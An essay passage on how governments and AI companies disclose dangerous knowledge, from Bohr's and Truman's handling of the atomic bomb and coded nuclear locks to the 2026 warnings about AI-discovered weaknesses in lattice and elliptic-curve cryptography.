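Six days later, Bohr tried to repair the damage in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). He compared the project's physicists with alchemists, praised the friendship between Britain and America, and mentioned "an eventual competition about the formidable weapon" and the problem of controlling it, but he did not mention the Soviet Union. Bohr, who had struggled to interpret Heisenberg's vague remarks in 1941, was asking a distracted prime minister to infer his main point from a hint. Oppenheimer knew of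 no reply to the letter.

Roosevelt was much more encouraging when he saw Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. The two leaders did so at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the following month. The official American edition of their memorandum, which prints a copy sent by Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, carries the date 18 September and a marginal note, "actually 19th". That edition leaves out the clause about Bohr. The text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* includes it ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the project). The leaders agreed that:

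- they would not accept the suggestion "that the world should be informed" with a view to international control, and would keep the matter in the utmost secrecy;
- they might, "after mature consideration", use a bomb against Japan;
- Britain and America would go on collaborating after the war;
- officials should look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

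Churchill also wrote to Cherwell that Bohr should be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

The leaders had rejected something Bohr never proposed. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted somebody with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, and a public explanation only after the governments had reached an understanding. On 22 September Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime science, discussed Bohr with Roosevelt and Cherwell. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records his belief that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb immediately, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and America keep the peace by controlling it. This was close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush was an unlikely opponent, because he favoured publishing almost everything once the war ended or the bomb was used, and worried that too close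 a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia.

In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written the next day, Bush reported that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret work. They supposed that Bohr had discussed only well-known physics with Frankfurter. But Roosevelt was disturbed that Frankfurter knew about the project at all, and Bohr lost his access to the president.

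### Whether an early approach would have worked

Holloway thinks Stalin would probably not have agreed to international control even if the Allies had kept him informed. In his view, Stalin was troubled by "not the atomic bomb as such, but the American monopoly of the bomb", and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. This is a strong objection to Bohr's hopes but a weaker one to his proposal. Oppenheimer says Bohr understood that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet government, and hoped that an early offer might change its policy. Nobody tested this, so Holloway's answer is a plausible judgement about Stalin's character.

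The secrecy Churchill defended kept very little from Stalin. By 1944 Soviet intelligence knew the bomb project existed and was also collecting its methods. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, supplied a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions and key information on implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it becomes critical. According to the best estimates Holloway gives, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. It tested one in August 1949, so the stolen methods, the kind of information Bohr wanted to withhold, saved perhaps two or three years.

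An announcement might still have helped the Soviet project by confirming what Soviet spies had reported. Beria, the secret police chief, feared that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources, and he would have had less reason to hold back if Roosevelt had confirmed them. He might also have suspected Roosevelt of taking part in the trick, but a private appeal for joint control seems an unlikely way to do that. So Bohr's plan offered an uncertain chance of avoiding the arms race, with some risk of speeding up the Soviet bomb.

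Bohr kept arguing for openness after the war. In 1948 he suggested to US secretary of state George Marshall that America offer immediate, mutual openness, and in June 1950 he published the argument in his open letter to the United Nations. He thought the countries that pioneered the technology should make the offer, because they had the most valuable information to give. He refused to support the Stockholm appeal, a contemporary petition to abolish nuclear weapons, because he believed any agreement had to begin with a full exchange of information. By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and neither government was likely to open its laboratories.

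### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

In summer 1945, Truman's advisers were still debating whether to tell Stalin about the bomb. According to the historian Gordin in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first wanted to tell him nothing. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, worried about how an ally would react if it learned of the bomb only when it was used. He thought that if the mood at the coming Potsdam conference was good, Truman should tell Stalin that America was developing atomic fission for war, that the work was going well, and that America would soon try to use a weapon. A committee of officials advising on the bomb also recommended telling the Russians.

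The successful test in New Mexico on 16 July made the leaders more willing to tell Stalin about the bomb, though not always for Stimson's reasons. Churchill had opposed telling him, but Stimson noted that he was now inclined to use the news "as an argument in our favor in the negotiations". Oppenheimer thought the leaders agreed to say something because it would spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing.

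On the evening of 24 July, after the day's meeting, Truman walked round the table to Stalin. He left his own interpreter, Charles Bohlen, behind so that the conversation would seem unimportant, and Stalin's interpreter translated. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation says that nobody has found an official record. It collects what four Americans and Britons later wrote:

- Truman wrote that he had "casually mentioned" a "new weapon of unusual destructive force". Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese.
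- Byrnes, repeating what Truman had told him, wrote of a new bomb far more destructive than any other, which America would use very soon unless Japan surrendered.
- Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, recalled Truman saying that Stalin did not seem to have any idea what he was talking about.
- Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted. Truman told him afterwards, "He never asked a question."

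Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote that Truman "didn't say 'an atomic bomb,' but we got the point at once". Molotov is a doubtful witness, since he said he was present for the conversation but nobody else saw him there. But none of the American accounts has Truman using the word "atomic" either.

Truman told Stalin much less about the bomb than Stimson had suggested, and less than he wrote in private. The next day, in his *Personal diary*, Truman (1945) called it "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and wrote that his scientists had found a way to cause the disintegration of the atom. Because his hint to Stalin was ambiguous, he could say later that he had informed his ally, and if Stalin did not understand, he had given nothing away.

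### What Stalin already knew

Truman's remark was vaguer than the intelligence Stalin already had. Fuchs had reported that the Americans planned a test for about 10 July and would use the bomb on Japan if it succeeded. The American ambassador, Averell Harriman, later guessed that the only new information in the remark was that the test had worked. Truman believed for the rest of his life that Stalin had not understood the hint, and said in 1959 that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon".

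Stalin already knew what the weapon was, so he could see that Truman was choosing not to name it. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet commander, thought Truman had approached Stalin "obviously with the goal of political blackmail". Molotov thought Truman wanted to shock the Soviets. Churchill's hope of using the bomb in negotiations gives this reading some support, but if Truman intended a threat, he made it so mildly that he thought Stalin had missed it. A sender who leaves out the main point usually assumes that the receiver doesn't know it. A receiver who does know it can ask why it was left out, and if he is suspicious, he will probably find a hostile reason.

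The evidence on what Stalin did next is mixed. Zhukov recalled him telling Molotov that evening that they needed to talk to Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up the work. Gordin concludes that Truman appears to have accelerated the Soviet programme. Holloway dates the real urgency to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Before then, he argues, none of the Soviet leaders grasped how important the bomb would be in international politics. Afterwards Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." Both accounts could be right if Stalin gave an order at Potsdam but committed few resources to it until August. Hiroshima was bombed so soon after the remark that the hint can hardly have made much difference to when the Soviet Union got its bomb.

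Harriman tried to explain the delay to Stalin just after Hiroshima. According to a record of their talk printed by The Open University, he said that for a long time no one had dared think the bomb would succeed, and that the Americans had learned for certain only a few days before Truman spoke. This was true of the test, but it did not explain why they had hidden the whole project from an ally for years. Molotov had recently told Harriman, with what looked to Harriman like a smirk, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to.

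### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a device that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Suppose the code has six digits and the weapon disables itself after five wrong attempts. A thief guessing at random would have a one in 200,000 chance of success. The principle is no more secret than that of a combination safe, but the engineering is much harder, because a thief with tools and time will try to wire around the lock instead of guessing the code. A good lock therefore has to sit deep among the components that make the weapon explode.

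American interest in these locks grew out of worry about weapons stationed with allies in Europe. A subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in late 1960 and recommended electronic devices to improve custody and control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy suitable devices for all the nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The congressional committee supported the decision but warned against putting the devices in every weapon system before anyone had experience operating them. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) traces how the locks developed.

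Locks on Soviet weapons would also protect Americans, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could start a nuclear war. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines how the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. In December 1962, about six months after Kennedy's order, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks publicly at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also explained the general concept to Soviet colleagues but withheld the detailed designs.

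Unlike Truman at Potsdam, McNaughton had no need to hint. He stated his main point and withheld the method. Some information did leak, since an enemy who knows that weapons need a code has a reason to attack the people who hold the code. But knowing that an American weapon was locked did not enable the Soviet Union to unlock it.

The Soviet Union later used its own coded devices to block unauthorised launches, but it is uncertain how much the American descriptions contributed. The Soviet leadership had always kept tight control of its warheads, at first by storing many of them apart from the forces that would fire them. As it put more missiles on alert, it would have needed a substitute for that arrangement anyway, and Soviet engineers could easily have thought of a lock themselves. The evidence shows at most that the American disclosure gave them a useful idea early and did little harm to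 the United States.

### When a general idea is enough

Ding's explanation is based on how complicated a safety technology is. A rival with competent engineers can develop a simple device after hearing the general idea. Much of the knowledge needed for a complex device comes from the experience of building it, so its builders have to work with the rival's engineers to pass it on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI policy use nuclear history, says that sharing complex technology takes robust technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. To help install an advanced lock, for example, American engineers might have to study a foreign warhead and reveal something about their own.

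A finished lock supplied by an enemy might also contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. The Soviet Union did not face this danger in 1962, because it could take the idea, design its own lock and test it in private. Its own engineers could judge whether locks were useful, so it did not have to believe that the Americans meant well.

Stalin would have been in a much weaker position if Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice. His spies could have confirmed that the bomb project was real, but he could not have checked whether the Americans would share control of it. If he had stopped work on a Soviet bomb and the Americans had deceived him, he would have been defenceless against theirs. Building a bomb would have been his safest response to the partial information, as it was to Truman's remark. An earlier and franker message would have left more time for talks, and Bohr was right that it would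 have looked less like a threat. But it could have made it safe for Stalin not to build a bomb only if the inspections and concessions had followed, and these would have required at least as much trust as the most complex technologies in Ding's study.

Ding's later cases show how long such trust takes to develop. After the Cold War, American and Russian specialists spent years working together on the security of nuclear weapons and materials, and visited once-secret sites. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began similar exchanges in the 1990s. By then the best American locks were far more complex than those of 1962, so a speech about the general idea would have helped China little. The exchanges with China collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

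## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several government agencies had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses in encryption. Such weaknesses are harder to discuss than American nuclear locks, because an attacker who hears of one knows there is something to find. American officials could describe the locks in public because knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone open it.

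The public often confused two sets of findings. The first, which Anthropic published on 30 November, was a group of results about lattices, the mathematical objects behind the newest encryption standards. The second was a set of weaknesses in encryption that the internet already uses. Anthropic and OpenAI had found these separately, and by 6 December neither had named the affected algorithms.

### Old encryption and new

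Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key over the open internet. It also lets them sign messages so that others know who sent them. These methods are secure only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. RSA, which dates from 1977, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In elliptic-curve cryptography, someone adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result, and an attacker has to work out the number. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys for the same security, so websites, phones and cryptocurrencies use them widely.

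In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them if one is built. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore published post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The two relevant here, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids are easy to solve with the secret key and extremely hard without it.

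### From a private briefing to a rumour about RSA

On 16 November Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers. The Berkeley computer scientist Recht (2026) writes in *Cryptopocalypse* that the briefing took place at a conference at MIT, with people from the cryptocurrency business also in the audience. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

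The news began to leak ten days later. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published a blog post that Recht dates to 26 November. The post was mostly about new proofs by OpenAI's models, but Aaronson added that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography.

Aaronson had not named an algorithm, and readers soon began guessing which one he meant. On Friday 27 November someone tweeted a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA, the best-known encryption method, at the common key size of 2,048 bits. On Saturday the Guardian reported that AI companies were withholding revelations that could cause "global chaos". On Sunday Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumour.

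CIRG then accidentally made matters worse. Its members had put up a website that listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement, and a cryptic tweet pointed people to it. Mallory Knodel, a specialist in internet policy, writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that people took the group's appearance as a sign of catastrophe, although it existed to give calm advice. They had some reason to, because leading cryptographers would also have formed such a group if encryption had collapsed, and visitors to the site could not tell that this one had been formed to explain why encryption still worked.

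The secret came out on Monday 30 November. One of the people briefed had tweeted a hash (a short fingerprint) of the paper's title, and someone used AI models to guess the title from it. Later that day Anthropic published the results, and CIRG published its assessment.

### Why the lattice results broke no system in use

NIST's standards use structured lattices, whose points follow an algebraic pattern. The pattern keeps keys short, but Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly with lattice size than cryptographers had expected.

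Leaving out smaller factors, CIRG's formula for the cost can be written as:

number of steps ≈ 2^(p × (log₂ n)²)

Here n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and p is a multiplier that increases with the number of blocks. If n doubles from 256 to 512, (log₂ n)² goes from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only about a quarter, whereas it would double in an ordinary exponential attack. The result surprised cryptographers because they had counted on larger blocks being far safer.

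However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size n fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, which raises p. At n = 256 the exponent is 64 × p. If p were 1, the attack would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, and cryptographers would have been right to panic. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, which puts p well above 15. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Older attacks need far less computation than the new one, and even they are far beyond anyone's reach.

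Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. None of the results concerned RSA.

Recht called all this "a total nothing result", which goes too far. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the lattice problems behind the standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and that researchers often improve an algorithm's constants, the fixed multipliers like p that make this one so slow. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but did not know whether they would ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

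CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

### Whether Anthropic should have published sooner

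Recht argued that there was no need for an embargo and that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had posted the paper online on 16 November. Aaronson, whom Recht accused of starting the panic, agreed on this point. He did not understand why the company had not released the paper once the rumours were circulating.

Anthropic had disclosed an attack more quickly in July 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster way to break HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate to become a standard. Anthropic described the method openly, and The Hacker News (2026) reported an announcement on NIST's public forum the same day. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, which an ordinary computer can manage. Anthropic published this practical attack at once but held back for two weeks an attack on ML-KEM that was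 far from practical, probably because organisations were already adopting ML-KEM, while HAWK was only a candidate.

CIRG's members spent the two weeks using AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could, then estimated the resources it would need. Their estimate became the main reason for staying calm on 30 November. Without it, an Anthropic paper about a fast quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new standards might have started a panic of its own.

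The silence between 26 and 30 November is harder to defend. Anthropic could have announced, without giving attackers anything they could use, that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that the result did not concern RSA, and that the paper would follow on Monday. But the company may have had a reason to avoid the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI had found the second set of weaknesses "in recent months" and had probably reported them to the government by then. If so, Anthropic could not honestly have denied knowing of problems with current encryption, and if it had denied only the RSA rumour, people would have asked about every other algorithm in turn.

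Aaronson said in his defence that he had "refused to lie" when commenters on his blog asked him about this. He compared himself to someone who hears meowing from a bag and is almost sure it contains a cat, but has also heard rumours of venomous snakes and live Ebola that he can neither confirm nor dismiss. This defends his answers to commenters better than it defends the "bombshells" sentence, which Recht found in the post itself. Aaronson could also have declined to answer, but because he had answered every question on his blog for 21 years, declining would have been a hint too.

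His statement was accurate. Anthropic did have a major result, and "one or more" turned out to be a sensible phrase. But the sentence didn't indicate how dangerous the discovery was. On 30 November he wrote that he had tried the week before to explain that current encryption was in no imminent danger. The attack needs a quantum computer, has enormous constants, and applies to systems that people currently use only in combination with others. The word "bombshells" reached many more people than the explanation did.

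Knodel thought everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate". This would be good advice if everyone with a partial account of a secret followed it, but Anthropic had briefed enough people that somebody was likely to talk, so it needed a short public statement ready for when they did.

### Two American warnings on one day

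Recht published his criticism on 1 December, assuming that the lattice paper was the bombshell. The next day the US government announced that there were other findings.

It did so in two statements with very different tones. The NSA, the American codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, issued one jointly with the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They wrote that American "SI" (short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI) companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

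The NSA also issued a statement of its own to the operators of national security systems, such as classified and military networks. It said the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The NSA told operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

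Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The statements are compatible. The NSA described the combined danger from the discoveries and future quantum computers, and its readers guard secrets that may have to last for decades. An attack that becomes practical in ten years is already a serious problem for them, because an enemy can record their messages today and decrypt them later. The joint statement described the current danger to everyone.

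But few readers would have worked this out, and the joint wording was itself ambiguous. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few important targets, or widespread in a few years, and a worried bank could not tell which the agencies meant.

It was also unclear which discoveries the warning referred to. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it might have meant Anthropic's lattice research, though two details suggested otherwise. The NSA had written of "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, also described further undisclosed breakthroughs only as a possibility. Confusing the lattice results with the secret findings could have led people to the wrong practical conclusion, because the former were a reason to hesitate over the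 new encryption and the latter were a reason to abandon the old.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a short statement that day supporting the guidance. On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, as VPNLab.io's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* (2026) reports. A second government had now vouched for the finding, which made it much harder to dismiss as hype from AI companies, although the public still had no way to check it.

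### Searching the guidance for clues

The NSA published a technical document with its warning, and cryptographers searched it for information missing from the press releases. In it, the agency told operators to look for algorithms not on its approved lists. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA family of signatures, and pairing-based cryptography.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded that the secret discovery affected 256-bit elliptic curves, whose keys are roughly 256 bits long. The examples excluded P-256, one of the most widely used curves, and EdDSA usually uses another curve of the same size. Pairing-based systems also mostly use curves with a security-relevant size of about 256 bits. He also noticed that the NSA was now allowing a hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit curve, against all its previous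 advice, and took this as a sign of haste.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA did not write that any of these algorithms was broken, and none of them is currently approved for national security systems. The NSA might have given much the same examples in a routine reminder, so the likelihood ratio for the list is not far above one. The sudden permission for the hybrid is better evidence, because a routine document is unlikely to have included it. But it suggests only that the NSA was in a hurry, not which algorithm it was worried about.

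In its guidance, the NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet be upgraded. It would hardly have recommended this for military networks if it knew of a practical attack, so the rumour that RSA had collapsed was probably false. The recommendation is weaker evidence about the shorter 2,048-bit keys, which the rumour was about.

Schneier, a veteran writer on security, reached the same conclusion as Valsorda and added that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. This may be independent confirmation, but the source is anonymous, and by then many people in the field had read the same document and made the same guess.

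Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" to mean weaker than expected. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. In an invented example where the AI models had found an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken because the new attack is hundreds of millions of times faster. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. If the attack took 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would need about twenty minutes. Readers who learned only that P-256 was "broken" could not tell whether the attack was practical.

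### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that settled some of these questions. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

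The table lists what each party revealed about the secret findings.

| Date | Who spoke | What they disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Three US agencies | AI companies had found problems in cryptography now in use, with no "immediate and widespread" threat | The companies, the algorithms and the size of the problem |
| 2 December | NSA alone | Together with quantum computing, the findings were a significant threat | Whether any algorithm in its guidance was affected |
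| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new and valid | What it was |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found mathematical weaknesses, which did not affect the new standards | The algorithms, the methods, the cost of an attack and the exact dates |

The companies said they do such research because they want to know what their models can do before releasing them, and because defenders gain time if a friendly researcher finds a weakness first. They added that people come to trust encryption because it survives repeated attempts to break it. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

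This last argument also limits what the companies can achieve by withholding their methods. Two laboratories had already found weaknesses independently, and both warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Since the announcement, every competent rival has known that some widely used system has a flaw in its mathematics and that AI models can find it. OpenAI had set thousands of agents to work in September because of a false rumour, so nobody could suppose that knowing a flaw existed was harmless. Only a few public-key systems are in wide use, so an attacker with enough computing power could also examine all of them.

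Withholding the method was still right. An attacker who has to rediscover it needs a strong model, money and some luck, and defenders can use the delay to replace the vulnerable systems. Withholding the exact discovery timelines also makes sense, because a rival who knew how long the search took, and roughly which model was available then, could estimate the cost of repeating it.

The case for concealing the names of the algorithms is weaker. A name would have saved an attacker some effort, but within a day cryptographers were publicly guessing that the warnings concerned 256-bit curves. Meanwhile, operators did not know which systems to replace first. Those who could move straight to post-quantum encryption hardly needed the name, because they would be replacing the old algorithms anyway. Concealment most hurt operators whose equipment could not be upgraded soon, because they had to choose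 a stopgap from hints.

### Bitcoin's fall

Bitcoin was the most exposed to such guesses, because its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and anyone who worked out an owner's secret key could spend the money. VPNLab.io put the price at about $59,500 on the morning of Thursday 3 December. Within hours it fell to $50,926, its lowest since August 2024, according to the CoinMetrics data in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, told CNBC that fears about cryptographic security after the NSA's call were driving the selling "in significant part".

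Bitcoin's price fell below $41,000 early on Saturday, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast to $100,000 and warned that bitcoin's decentralised governance could slow an upgrade of its encryption. The companies' joint statement, published later that day, helped only a little. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

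The warning cannot explain the whole decline, because more than half of the fall since early November had happened by Thursday morning. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, reports other causes given by the data firm Trading Economics, including a $6.3 billion hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October and the prospect of tighter monetary policy. The drop of about 30 per cent between Thursday and Saturday is much easier to connect with the warning.

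The fall in price is also poor evidence of whether investors misunderstood the warning. Even investors who expected no thefts for some years had reason to sell if the curve had become weaker and thousands of independent participants had to agree on a replacement. But one would also expect a fall of this size if investors had panicked about an attack within days.

### Who should have spoken

The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blamed much of the confusion on who spoke and who didn't. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but it published only one short statement, late on 3 December. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised to retire the old ones sooner, but did not seem to address the secret findings. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor.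 Academic cryptographers were mostly silent, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had been sworn to secrecy.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed, that the matter was serious, and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right. Prince had been briefed, but his advice might have been a precaution rather than a report of what he had heard.

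Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. CIRG's work on the lattice results supports his proposal. Its members could examine the mathematics, had no product to sell, and gave a number with their reassurance. But CIRG could discuss the lattice attack because Anthropic was publishing it the same day. For the secret findings, such a group could have published only its conclusions, and the public would have had to trust its members, though they would still have been easier to trust than the NSA.

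The NSA's reputation goes back partly to the 1970s, when it reviewed the IBM cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The tables that scramble the data changed during development, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen them. Critics suspected sabotage. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier and had chosen the tables to withstand it. They had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack.

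The critics were wrong about the tables, but they had good reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a short 56-bit key was enough. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key in less than three days. Advice without reasons can therefore be sound in one part and harmful in another, and outsiders may need decades to find out which part is which. DES users got the stronger tables automatically. In 2026 the NSA needed thousands of organisations to spend money on its advice, so it mattered much more whether they believed the agency.

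### Whether the warning prompted defensive action

Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is the best evidence that the warning was sincere. Endorsing government guidance costs a company almost nothing, but replacing the encryption in all its systems within months is expensive, and would make little sense if the company had invented or greatly exaggerated the danger. It does not show that the public warning worked, because both companies already knew what they had found.

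Four days was too short to see much beyond promises from anyone else. NIST said it would soon release a more aggressive timetable. The wider effect will be hard to measure even later, because the migration was already speeding up. Google had moved its recommended deadline to 2029 in March. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. An NSA requirement was also due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Organisations that upgrade in 2027 may therefore be responding to the warning, one of these deadlines, or both.

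Still, the warning very probably hastened some upgrades. It came from the agency that knows most about codebreaking, it had the support of eight of the largest technology companies, and it included advice that administrators could follow without understanding the discovery. Soghoian worries that some will now follow it too quickly, since a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

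The government also responded by restricting the research. According to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. OpenAI had earlier told its researchers to stay away from the subject. Schneier expected that to help for a few months, until openly available models caught up. If he is right, the restrictions will mostly delay researchers who would have reported their findings.

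### Whether it conveyed the right level of danger

The warning gave people a much poorer sense of how worried to be. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both groups were reading the same few sentences, from which the public could not tell whether the companies had found a slight weakness in a mathematical assumption or a way to break an algorithm completely.

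The joint statement of 5 December was a clear improvement. It separated the two sets of findings, said the new standards were not affected, and replaced "immediate and widespread" with a plainer assurance that there was no immediate threat to the public. None of this helped an attacker much, and the agencies could have said nearly all of it three days earlier, before the worst of bitcoin's fall. The statement did not say how long the public would remain safe. The companies may not have known, since that depends on how quickly AI models improve the attack.

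A rough lower limit on the cost of an attack would have helped more than any adjective. CIRG had given such a limit for the lattice results when it wrote that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would not be enough. For the secret findings, an independent panel might have announced that no known attack could recover a key for less than, say, a billion dollars' worth of computing. A rival would have learned roughly how strong the attack was, which is a real drawback. But a bank could have compared the figure with the value of what it was protecting and decided whether to replace its encryption over the weekend or do it properly over the next year.

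## Delayed and withheld AI models as messages to competitors

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic published its lattice results, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model. He wrote about the risks of AI in general but described no specific discovery that a competitor could check or copy. Competitors therefore had to judge how worried Anthropic was mainly from how much it gave up by delaying.

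### What Anthropic announced

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American AI legislation and offered Anthropic's own actions "as a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Three of these actions hold models back:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data.
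- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
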